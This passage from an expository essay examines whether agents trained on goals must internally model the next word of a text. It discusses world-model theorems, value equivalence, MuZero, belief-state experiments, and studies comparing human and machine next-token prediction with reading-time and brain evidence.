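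But all these agents had an explicit model of the environment, which they had learned by exploring and used to plan. The recovery method used only the agents' choices, not that model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test whether training on goals creates one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

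If the agent can choose at random, the theorem holds only if its failure rate is below one half, and even then the guarantee is weaker. An agent that flips a coin for every either-or bet succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but we can't infer anything about its internal model from its choices. For a door that opens half the time, with 50 pushes and a failure rate of 0.05, allowing random choice raises the largest possible error from 0.073 to 0.116.

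Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't choose at random. This makes the theorem more relevant to real agents, because they don't have to handle goals as complicated as "at most 25 times in 50 pushes", which covers more than 600 trillion orders of success and failure. The simpler goals have only two alternatives, such as having the door open on one push or having it stay shut for $m$ pushes in a row. If the door opens 10 percent of the time, it stays shut for 21 pushes in a row with probability 10.9 percent and for 22 with probability 9.8 percent. A perfect agent therefore switches from the second alternative to the first when $m$ goes from 21 to 22, which reveals the probability.

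The extension to hidden states matters to the claim because agents often read to find out something they can't see. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete the required number of attempts. The agent only has to judge which bet to choose at the start.

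However, the goals in this proof refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even an ideal agent may not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly. This is a serious limitation because both the discount factor and the parcel robot's penalty for each door favour speed.

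### Agents that are good at only some things

Richens and colleagues require an agent to have a low failure rate on every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unrealistic for a general agent. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses each action using only the current state and the goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

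Small shortcomings can add up quickly. If an agent does 99 percent as well as possible on one step and has to repeat the step six times, it does only about 94 percent as well as possible overall. To stay within 5 percent of the best possible result over 50 repetitions, it would have to do about 99.9 percent as well as possible each time. Few real agents are therefore likely to meet the original theorem's condition for deep goals, although this doesn't refute the theorem, which sets a maximum depth.

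Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, where a transition is a particular action in a particular state leading to a particular result. They ask the agent to choose between having the result happen exactly $k$ times and exactly $k+1$ times. If the agent performs well on these goals, the error for that transition is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P)$$

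where $N$ is the number of attempts. The next table compares this guarantee with the earlier ones, for 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.05.

| Guarantee | Largest error when $P = 0.5$ | Largest error when $P = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.073 | 0.014 |
| Cifuentes, for agents that choose at random | 0.116 | 0.047 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.025 | 0.011 |

For the rare event, all three errors are larger than the probability itself. The procedure that Lu and colleagues describe also needs the true probability as an input, so we can use it to check a model but not to discover an unknown environment.

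Any model built from the agent's behaviour provably must differ from the real environment outside the transitions that pass the test. An agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of things that don't affect its tasks. For example, the robot that looks only for the number word in the notice can succeed with a completely wrong model of the rest of the notice.

### From worlds to words

Researchers can use the theorem to obtain a language model if the goals are about words. Suppose the robot presses a button to reveal each word of a notice. The state includes the words so far, the action is pressing the button, and $P$ is the probability of a particular next word. Researchers could ask the robot to bet on how often "room" will come next in 50 notices that begin "the parcel is in". If it's good at such bets for every word and every beginning, they can work out next-word probabilities from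 its choices. But rewarding the robot for winning these bets would be rewarding it for predicting text, which the claim rules out.

If all the goals are about parcels, the proof no longer shows that the robot must model the words. The robot can follow notices that give a room number and notices that give a description without knowing how common each kind is, so we can't infer the proportions from its choices. It may need some expectations about text, for example to decide whether to wait for the rest of a long notice. But for that it only needs to know how likely the rest is to be useful, not which words it will contain.

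Wording matters more to an agent that writes. If a text game accepts "take lamp" and rejects "grab lamp", the player has to know that the game responds differently to the two commands, but doesn't need to know how often people write "take" or "grab". Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment, and that what it should include depends on what is useful for prediction and decisions. Researchers have formalized a related idea as "value equivalence".

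The theorem also needs an agent that can pursue many different goals, while the claim is about an agent with its own goal. Researchers can't ask the parcel robot to bet on doors if it only ever fetches parcels. By watching it, they can usually learn only whether some quantity is above or below a threshold. For example, the detour to the notice is worthwhile only if the robot understands more than 2 in 11 notices. A robot that has learned to make the detour whenever it is worthwhile would make it whether it understood 3 in 11 notices or 10 in 11.

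A single reward can still involve many goals. An agent rewarded for following any written instruction has to pursue whatever the instruction describes, and Read to Fight Monsters sets a new goal in each game. The theorem is more relevant to these agents, especially since its proof uses only a small set of goals. But it still describes what they must know about the consequences of their actions, not how they must process their instructions. A robot could follow all 252 room descriptions by looking them up in a table, and its success would imply as much about its knowledge of the building as if it had understood them.

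Rare events are a much bigger problem for language than for doors, because most words are unlikely at any given point in a text. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most about 70 tokens can each have a probability above 1.4 percent. With 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.05, the recovered model could give a probability of 0 to every token at or below that level. If one of those tokens then appeared, the model's perplexity would be infinite. The bound of Richens and colleagues guarantees an error of no more than 10 percent for a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 only when goals have about 2.1 million subgoals. An agent may know more than the bound guarantees, but we couldn't infer that from its competence.

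Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that someone can recover the probabilities from the policy. Suppose an agent answers the bets about the door from a table that lists "turn right" when $k$ is 0 to 24 and "turn left" when it is 25 to 50. Anyone can work out from this table that the door opens about half the time, but no part of the agent computes that probability. Richens and colleagues similarly note that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

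They also note that a capable agent's internal activity must encode the model, because that activity determines the policy. This doesn't establish the middle version of the claim, because when the agent considers one bet, its activity may contain only its answer to that bet. Researchers would have to combine its answers to many bets to get a probability.

The weak version of the claim is true by definition, because an agent that acts correctly on a wide range of new texts has extracted the meaning it needs. These results support premise 3 only for differences between texts that change what the agent should do, and even then the agent may handle those differences without general rules. The results give some support to the middle version if the agent's goals depend on which words come next, but they don't support the strong version, because an agent with a separate text predictor can behave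 exactly like one with a table of answers.

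## Whether the internal model must predict the next word

An agent that reads well has to connect words with their meanings, so it represents at least some regularities of language. Premise 4 is that this amounts to modelling language. A language model gives $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$. The agent needs $p(m \mid x)$, the probability of each meaning $m$ given the text, where $m$ covers only the part of the meaning that matters to the agent's goal. Premise 4 holds only if a system that can work out $m$ from $x$ must also represent $p(x)$.

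### Two ways to work out a meaning

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

$$p(m \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid m)\,p(m)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad p(x) = \sum_{m} p(x \mid m)\,p(m)$$

An agent could learn how people express each meaning, $p(x \mid m)$, and how common each meaning is, $p(m)$, and then apply the rule. Such an agent would have a language model, because summing $p(x \mid m)\,p(m)$ over all meanings gives the probability of the text. But an agent can also learn to map texts directly to meanings, as a classifier does, without calculating anything on the right-hand side.

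To compare two meanings, divide one version of the rule by the other:

$$\frac{p(m_1 \mid x)}{p(m_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid m_1)}{p(x \mid m_2)} \times \frac{p(m_1)}{p(m_2)}$$

The probability of the text has cancelled out. If people use one phrase a thousand times less often than another regardless of what they mean, a reader can ignore the difference in frequency, but a language model can't. So premise 4 is false as a matter of logic, although it could still be true of the agents that training produces.

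### Two bits that the robot can ignore

Suppose the parcel is again equally likely to be in any of 12 rooms, and a display shows the notice one word at a time. Every notice starts with the room, as in "room seven", and then continues in one of four equally likely ways: "has the parcel", "holds your package", "contains a delivery" or "hides today's box". There are 48 possible notices, so each carries about 5.6 bits of information ($\log_2 48$). The robot needs only the room, which accounts for about 3.6 of those bits ($\log_2 12$).

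The other 2 bits are all in the verb. Every notice begins with "room", so that word carries no information, and the last two words carry none because the verb determines them. A next-token predictor has to assign the four verbs equal probability, then store which one appeared to predict how the notice ends. The robot can set off as soon as it has read the number, and it loses no points by discarding the rest.

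In this example, the terms in Bayes' rule are $p(x \mid m) = 1/4$, $p(m) = 1/12$ and $p(x) = 1/48$, so the probability of the right room is 1. If 70 percent of notices used "has", then $p(x)$ for one of those notices would rise to 7/120, but the probability of the right room would still be 1.

Keeping the 2 bits does not increase the robot's reward, but the robot may keep them anyway, as Liu and colleagues' office agent kept the wording of its signs.

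### Three levels of representation

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) sets out formally how much information an agent's internal state has to preserve. Let $h$ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. An encoder $\phi$ turns the history into an internal state $z = \phi(h)$. The paper defines three kinds of encoder.

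- A value-sufficient encoder gives two histories the same internal state only if $Q^*(h_1, a) = Q^*(h_2, a)$ for every action $a$. Here $Q^*$ is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible.
- A self-predictive encoder preserves enough to predict the expected reward and the agent's own next internal state, so that $P(z' \mid h, a) = P(z' \mid z, a)$.
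- An observation-predictive encoder preserves enough to predict the expected reward and what the agent will observe next, so that $P(o' \mid h, a) = P(o' \mid z, a)$. The agent must also be able to update its internal state from each new observation without going back over its history.

Self-prediction needs the condition about reward because an encoder that always gives the same internal state can predict its next state perfectly, even though that state contains no information about the input.

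Ni and colleagues prove that every observation-predictive encoder is self-predictive and every self-predictive encoder is value-sufficient, but the reverse isn't always true. For example, suppose a green ticket is worth 50 points at the exit. A red ticket is worth either 100 points or nothing, with equal probability, and the robot finds out which at a desk on the way. Both tickets are worth 50 points on average, so a value-sufficient encoder can treat them as the same. A self-predictive encoder has to tell them apart, because the robot's state at the desk will depend on which ticket it holds.

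| Encoder | Must separate the 12 rooms | Must separate the tickets | Must separate the 4 verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-sufficient | Yes | No | No |
| Self-predictive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Observation-predictive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the observations are words, predicting the next observation means predicting the next token. According to Ni and colleagues, an agent that perfectly learns to estimate value from reward is guaranteed only a value-sufficient encoder, though a real network may preserve much more information. Zhu makes a similar distinction, calling a representation "control-sufficient" if an agent using it can do as well as one with access to the whole history.

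Ni and colleagues also trained agents that used the same learning algorithm but different representations. On simulated walking robots, they added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. The more numbers they added, the worse the agents performed, and the decline was much steeper for agents that predicted observations than for those that predicted their own internal states. Most text is as irrelevant to a robot looking for a parcel as these random numbers, so the result suggests that predicting all of it could be a burden.

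But the agents trained on reward alone did even worse, although they never had to predict the random numbers. An agent that doesn't have to predict something may still find it hard to learn to ignore it. On 20 small grid-world tasks, where the agent saw only part of its surroundings and earned a reward only for finishing, the agents that predicted observations did best. Ni and colleagues expected this because the observations had no noise. This gives designers a good reason to add prediction when rewards are rare, but it doesn't show that training on reward would produce prediction.

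### Planning without predicting everything

An agent that plans needs some way to predict the results of its actions, which might seem to bring back the need to predict text. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that a planner can manage with much less. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, a planner repeatedly calculates

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right]$$

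where $v$ is an estimate of the future reward from each state, $A$ is the action that the policy chooses, and $S'$ is the next state. Two models of the environment are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions $v$, if they give the same answer for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the robot has to plan for tomorrow's notice before seeing it. An accurate model gives each of the 48 notices a probability of 1/48. A cruder model includes only notices that say "has the parcel" and gives each of the 12 rooms a probability of 1/12. The number of points the robot will earn depends only on the room, so both models lead to the same plans. But the cruder model is useless as a language model, because it gives three-quarters of the notices a probability of 0, which makes its perplexity infinite.

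The more policies and functions a model has to handle, the fewer models qualify. If it has to handle all of them, only a perfect model of the environment is left. Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly this happens in an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. With $j$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the transition probabilities have at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - jk\big)$$

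dimensions of freedom left. This reaches 0 when $j = |A|$ and $k = |S|$.

This seems to support premise 4 only if some of the agent's goals depend on the wording of the text. An agent with enough different goals would need an accurate model of everything, including text, but the functions have to be independent, because adding one that is a weighted sum of the others rules out no further models. If the states are the 48 notices, determining their probabilities takes 48 independent functions. Any function that depends only on the room is a weighted sum of 12 basic ones, one for each room, so $k$ can't exceed 12 however many parcel tasks the robot learns. For each state and action, 36 of the 48 probabilities remain free, because the model has to get the total for each room right but can divide that total among the four wordings in any way.

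Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on a four-room grid, a simple game of catch and balancing a pole on a cart. They compared value-equivalent models with models fitted by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as possible, as next-token prediction does for text. Both kinds of model learned from the same random behaviour and had limited capacity. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and in the grid and the game of catch their advantage was greatest when capacity was smallest. An agent with little spare capacity therefore has a reason not to model irrelevant text. However, the researchers chose which functions the models had to get right, so the experiments don't show what a network would learn from reward alone.

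### What MuZero learned

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays Go, chess and shogi better than any human, and it plans with a model it learns for itself. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

1. One network turns the current position into an internal state.
2. Another takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
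3. A third estimates how much future reward to expect from an internal state and which actions look promising there.

MuZero uses these networks to simulate many sequences of moves and picks an action based on the results. Training compares its predictions with the rewards it received, the value of later positions and the actions its search favored. It never has to predict what the board or screen will look like. That makes it close to a goal-trained agent, although it also learns to predict its reward.

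The theory of value equivalence partly explains why this works. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extends the theory to predictions over an unlimited number of steps. He and colleagues cite its proof that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's training error limits how far the model can be from value equivalence. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) analysed this type of training mathematically in a class of linear systems with random noise. It points out that MuZero learns only indirectly how its internal states change, by predicting costs, values and actions at later steps.

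*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted the internal states of a small version of MuZero that used only four numbers for each state. These states reflected essential parts of how the environment changed, even though MuZero had learned from a single reward signal. This is good evidence that reward can produce some kind of world model. But He and colleagues note that the study also found the model's predicted transitions could differ a lot from the real ones.

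To measure how good the model was, He and colleagues trained 30 programs on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the video game Breakout. Over one or two steps, the programs predicted their rewards almost perfectly. The errors grew over longer sequences, even when the programs followed their usual behaviour, so the models weren't fully value equivalent. The models were also less accurate for actions the programs rarely took. When the researchers made the programs plan without their learned preference for promising actions, planning failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout.

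MuZero had therefore learned a model that worked mainly for behavior close to its own. An agent that learned to use text in the same way might be good at predicting the phrases that usually affect its decisions and very bad at predicting everything else.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a network to MuZero that reconstructed the board or screen from the internal state, and trained it together with the rest. Across two board games and three video games, this made little overall difference to how well the program played. Keeping a full picture of its observations seems to have neither helped nor hurt MuZero much in earning reward.

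The reconstructions are harder to interpret, because the extra training encouraged MuZero to preserve the information needed to produce them. They were accurate for familiar positions in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout they could leave out the ball. The game depends on the ball, but it covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction error. Similarly, a model may predict most words in a text well even if it overlooks the word "not", although the same mistake will send a robot to the wrong room.

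### Tracking what matters and what doesn't

Two experiments with artificial data show more clearly how the training objective affects what a network tracks. In both, researchers knew the exact process that generated the data, so they could calculate the ideal belief state, which is the probability an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state of the process after seeing the data so far.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on next-token prediction. If $\eta$ is a row of probabilities for the hidden states and the observer sees token $x$, the updated belief is

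$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while producing $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One process had three hidden states, and its belief states formed a fractal pattern. A linear map from 64 numbers inside the transformer reproduced this pattern, even when the researchers fitted the map to 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The pattern disappeared when they matched the inputs with the wrong belief states, so fitting the map wasn't enough to produce it.

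Another process produced two random bits, then a third that showed whether they were different, and repeated this pattern. The first bit helps to predict the third but not the second, which is random. The transformers kept track of the first bit from the start, although they could have looked back at it later. Distances between their internal states matched distances between the ideal belief states very closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), and those between next-token probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). Training on the next token had therefore taught the networks about the whole future of the sequence.

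*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) reports a similar analysis of networks that learned from reward. In one task, a sign at the start of a long corridor shows an agent which way to turn at the far end to find treasure. To choose correctly, the agent has to remember the sign until it gets there. The researchers estimated how many bits of information the network's memory contained about the ideal belief state. For a corridor 50 steps long, the maximum possible was about 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network with less than 5 bits got the highest possible score.

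They then added variables that drifted at random and had nothing to do with the treasure, and gave the agent a noisy reading of each one at every step. During training, the agent's memory came to contain more information about the corridor and less about the drifting variables. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. The same happened in a task about climbing a mountain.

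A network that had to predict its next observation would have needed to track the drifting variables, because the best guide to a variable's next reading is an estimate of its current value. Lambrechts and colleagues' agent could have modelled its whole input, but it increasingly modelled only the part that affected its reward. Their result is therefore the more direct evidence against premise 4.

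But the network always retained some information about the irrelevant variables. With four of them, its memory still contained more information about them than about the corridor, because there was so much more to store. An agent trained on text could likewise retain enough information about irrelevant words for a probe to predict some of them. Words may also be harder to ignore than the drifting variables, which were separate from everything useful, because the same word can convey both the meaning the agent needs and irrelevant style.

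The two studies also used different types of network, tasks and measurements, and neither trained the same network for both prediction and reward. Shai and colleagues looked for information that a linear map could extract, while Lambrechts and colleagues used a method that could detect information in any form. A fairer test would train two identical networks in the same environment, one to predict its observations and the other to earn reward.

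Some later work builds beliefs into the agent's design instead of leaving the network to form its own. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes an agent whose internal state has one part for its best estimate and another for its uncertainty. The policy takes only these two parts as input. This may be a good way to build an agent, but it doesn't show whether reward alone would have produced the same division.

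### When predicting words pays

The case for premise 4 is much better when the text is hard to read. Suppose a fault hides the room number on the display, and two people write the notices. The one responsible for rooms 1 to 6 uses "has" 70 percent of the time, and the one responsible for rooms 7 to 12 uses it 10 percent of the time. If the robot sees "has the parcel", there is a 7 in 8 chance that the parcel is in rooms 1 to 6. By searching those rooms first, it opens an average of

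$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 3.5 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 9.5 = 4.25$$

doors, compared with 6.5 if it ignores the verb. The verb, which was useless before, now saves the robot 2.25 doors.

The robot still doesn't need to know how common the verb is. If the two people used "has" 35 and 5 percent of the time, the chance would still be 7 in 8, and the best search would be the same. But the robot now has a reason to learn something about who uses which words.

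Blurred words create a stronger need for prediction. If $c$ is the text so far, $y$ is a blurred image of the next word, and the blur depends only on which word it is, then the probability that the word is $w$ is

$$p(w \mid c, y) \propto p(y \mid w)\, p(w \mid c)$$

The last term is a next-token probability. The robot does not need it when the word is clear in the image, but has nothing else to go on when the word is completely illegible. If the amount of blur varies, the robot has to combine the same probability with visual evidence of different strengths, which is easier if it works out the probability separately. The speech recognisers that developed internal language models faced a similar problem with unclear sounds.

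Unlike the robot, a recogniser has to write down the exact word, so it can't treat "parcel" and "package" as the same. The robot needs only their combined probability, and once it has read the number, it doesn't need to predict anything.

It can also pay to act before someone has finished speaking. Let $V(c)$ be the score that the robot expects if it acts on the words it has heard so far. It should wait for one more word if

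$$\sum_{w} p(w \mid c)\, V(c, w) - V(c) > \text{the cost of waiting}$$

This formula contains next-token probabilities, but the agent can group together all the words that would leave it in the same position, so a self-predictive encoder is enough. In a long conversation, the agent may be able to group fewer words together, because small differences in someone's answer can affect what it should say next.

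If an agent's actions are tokens, its policy $\pi(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$ has the same form as a language model because it gives a probability to each possible next token. But these are the probabilities that the agent will write each token, and they may have little to do with what other people write. If all four notices are equally good at getting a reader to the right room, an agent can earn the highest reward by always using the same one and giving the other three a probability of 0. To influence readers, the agent has to predict how they will respond to a given text. This is another case of predicting something from text, and it doesn't require the probability of the text itself.

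If readers object to strange phrasing, the agent has to know which phrasings they accept but not how often people use each one, just as the text-game player has to know which commands work but not how often people use them. The agent would have to match human frequencies if, for example, its reward depended on whether a judge who read thousands of its messages could tell them from messages written by people, but using that reward is very close to training the agent to model text.

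The remaining argument for prediction is that an agent might have many goals that together depend on nearly everything in a text. One task might require the room, another the identity of the writer and a third an exact copy of the notice. The probabilities of meanings and texts are related by

$$p(m) = \sum_{x} p(m \mid x)\, p(x)$$

Suppose an agent knows how common each meaning is and can work out the probability of each meaning given any text. If the only meanings that matter are the 12 rooms, this gives 12 equations for the unknown probabilities of the 48 notices, so many language models fit what the agent knows. If its goals distinguish all 48 notices, there are 48 equations and only one solution, because knowing how common each combination of meanings is amounts to knowing how common each notice is.

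The weak point in this argument is $p(m)$, because an agent that can read every notice clearly before it acts doesn't need to know how common each meaning is. Having many goals gives the agent a reason to notice every detail of a text, but not to predict those details.

### When the middle and strong versions become likely

The middle version, in which someone can read next-token probabilities from the agent's state, becomes likely when two conditions are both met. The agent often has to act on text that is unclear, unfinished or still to come, and its goals depend on so many features of the text that it can treat few words as interchangeable. An agent rewarded for interpreting live speech over a bad telephone line would come close to meeting both conditions. The parcel robot, with a clear notice and one goal, meets neither. A single goal can meet the second condition if it depends on the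 exact words, as transcription does.

The middle version could also be true of an agent that doesn't need the information, because training never removed it. Lambrechts and colleagues' results suggest that this is more likely early in training than late. That would also be a poor basis for predicting what other agents will do, since it depends on what each network happens to keep.

The separate part that the strong version requires is most likely to develop if many decisions depend on the same expectations about words, because working them out once is then more efficient than building them into each decision. Varying amounts of noise would help for the same reason. But if the agent's goals allow it to treat "parcel", "package" and "box" as the same word, this part may give only their combined probability. Researchers who extracted it would then have a model of which meanings are likely to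 come next, and would still have to add the probability of each word.

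## People and reward-trained chatbots as test cases

If an agent needed to be good at next-token prediction to use language well, every skilled user of language would be good at it. People use language skilfully to achieve goals, and so do chatbots that developers have trained further on reward. Both can therefore show whether a system can be very good with language and still be poor at predicting text. They can't show what an agent would learn from reward alone, because neither learned language that way.

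### How well people guess the next token

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, gave 60 people the task that language models train on. The participants were staff and advisers of the AI safety lab Redwood Research, or members of a Facebook group. Each worked through part of a web page, guessing one token at a time and seeing the right answer after every guess.

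Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, a model about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, did better than every player. (The post in which the researchers first described the study, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gave GPT-3 only 49 percent, but the gap is large either way.)

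Some of this gap arises because a token may be only part of a word, so a player could have the right word in mind and still enter the wrong token. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But that filter also removed many rare names, which language models tend to know better than people do, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from excluding partial words.

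### Estimating a person's perplexity

A language model learns how likely every possible next token is, and a single best guess leaves out most of that information. Readers can't write down 50,000 probabilities for each word, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity by having people compare two tokens at a time.

In a second game, 54 people read the start of a text and saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each player chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent, that a given candidate was real. A player who chose 80 percent thought that candidate four times as likely as the other to be real.

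These ratios are enough to work out a probability. If $h(x \mid c)$ is the probability that a person gives to token $x$ after the text $c$, and $y$ is the real next token, then

$$h(y \mid c) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose there are only three tokens and the real one is "seven". If a player thinks "nine" is just as likely and "the" is half as likely, the ratios are 1, 1 and 0.5. They add up to 2.5, so the player's probability for "seven" is 1/2.5, or 40 percent.

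With a full vocabulary, the sum has about 50,000 terms. Most of them are tiny, so the researchers used GPT-2 small to pick likely tokens and weighted each ratio to correct for how often GPT-2 would pick that token. They also had to combine answers from different people by assuming that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, an assumption the original post calls "dubious".

People's estimated perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It uses only about 10 sampled tokens per text, so it tends to miss the rare tokens that a person wrongly considers likely, which makes people look better than they are. But it also penalises people who are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude only that human perplexity is probably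 high.

Older estimates don't settle whether people predict text better than a small language model. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that each character of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a human guesser. At 4.5 characters per token, that is a perplexity of between about 7 and 60, which is too wide a range to answer the question. Shlegeris and colleagues reject another widely quoted figure, a human perplexity of 12, which came from asking people how human some sentences sounded and extrapolating far beyond the data.

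### Practice and hidden skill

The most common objection in the post's comments was that the players were beginners. When researchers say that a program is better than people at the board game Go, they mean very talented people who have played for years, and nobody has practiced guessing tokens like that. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26 and 32 percent. This suggests that a few hours of practice don't help much, but it is little evidence of what a few years would do.

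One commenter made a more serious version of the objection, arguing that the brain contains a very good predictor of language that isn't directly connected to the hand that types the guesses. If someone attached GPT-3 to a robot body and made it play the same game on a screen without training it to do so, it would also do badly, but that wouldn't show that it couldn't predict text. The commenter argued that people must have good predictors because they are better than GPT-3 at writing, mathematics and other tasks that language models learn by predicting text.

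But people could be better at those tasks for other reasons. Another commenter suggested that people are much better than GPT-3 at predicting what someone is trying to communicate, but much worse at predicting the exact words. Perplexity depends heavily on the exact words, so a person could understand a text very well without any part of the brain matching GPT-3's perplexity. Premise 4 therefore fails as a matter of logic, because the probability of a meaning is different from the probability of a text. The reply was that a brain can't know in advance which details will matter later, so a brain with plenty of capacity should try to predict everything. That is a good reason to learn from prediction, but it doesn't show that people end up better at prediction than language models.

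### Evidence from reading times

Reading offers a test that doesn't depend on a game. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with how long readers spend on each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews this research. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Since then, the relationship has reversed. Many words are far more predictable to the best models than to readers.

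Oh and Linzen think that memory explains most of the difference. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens or words, about 150,000 times as many. The model also forgets much less of what it reads. For example, "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" continues with "Tupelo". A reader who doesn't know this might give 1,000 cities equal probability, while a model that knows it might give "Tupelo" a probability of 90 percent. The reader then gets about 10 bits of information from the word and the model gets about 0.15, though both can understand the sentence equally well.

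Language models also keep an exact record of the text in front of them. When a passage repeats earlier text, they predict the repeated words with probabilities near 1, and people don't. Induction heads do this kind of copying in language models, and even good readers largely lack the skill.

These results make it hard to attribute people's poor scores to the token game, but they don't show that people know less about English than models do. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that language models may have scored better partly because they can store more general knowledge than a person. Someone who has never heard of Tupelo lacks a fact about Elvis rather than about grammar. Next-token prediction rewards both kinds of knowledge, so if a good language model needs both, a person can be a skilled speaker without being a good language model.

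People are still far better at prediction than the robot that reads only room numbers. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), 50 people went through a podcast transcript and guessed each of its 5,113 words from the ten words before it. On average, they were right 28 percent of the time, while always guessing "the" would have been right 6 percent of the time.

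The most common guess among the 50 people was right for about 36.8 percent of the words, compared with 36.0 percent for GPT-2. (Shlegeris and colleagues describe the 28 percent as the whole group's score, but it is the average for individuals.) People and GPT-2 mostly found the same words easy, with a correlation of 0.79. So language skill doesn't require predicting words as well as a modern language model does, but people can still predict them substantially well, and this ability may well help them.

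### Whether brains predict words during ordinary listening

Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people predict the next word all the time, not only when asked. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in contact with their brains, listened to the same podcast without being told to predict anything.

The researchers represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures aspects of its meaning and use. They fitted a linear model to predict the activity at each electrode from the embedding. A word's embedding predicted brain activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the patient heard the word. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, the activity beforehand matched the predicted word, and the activity afterwards matched the word the patient heard. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain continuously predicts the next word, as a language model does.

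However, neighbouring words carry information about each other. Someone who hears "Statue of" will probably hear "Liberty" next, so even if the brain responded only to "Statue", its activity would be a good indicator of "Liberty". An analysis like Goldstein and colleagues' could then detect "Liberty" in brain activity before the person heard it, even though the brain had not predicted it.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested whether this could produce the supposed signs of prediction. As Antonello (2026) describes in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Schönmann's team replaced the brain with two systems that can't predict anything. One represented only the current word, and the other only the current sound. Both showed the same signs of prediction as the brain.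 A common correction, which removes what one word reveals about the next, didn't solve the problem.

Azizpour (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested whether brain activity before a word resembles activity after it, as it should if the brain activates the word early. Signals before the word appeared in two kinds of brain recording and remained after a correction for links between words, but they had no stable overlap with the activity after the word. The brain did show clear traces of words it had already heard.

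*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) offers another explanation for why language models match brains so well. To predict text, a model has to learn many features of language, such as grammar and topic. A brain needs many of the same features to understand speech, even if it never predicts a word. Antonello and Huth found that the parts of a language model best at predicting future words matched the brain less well than other parts. If brains and models matched because both predict words, the parts best at prediction should have matched best.

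The same explanation could apply to more recent findings. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) found that the order of layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 corresponds to the order in which activity unfolds in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language. Two systems that build up meaning in similar stages would produce this pattern whether or not both were predicting words.

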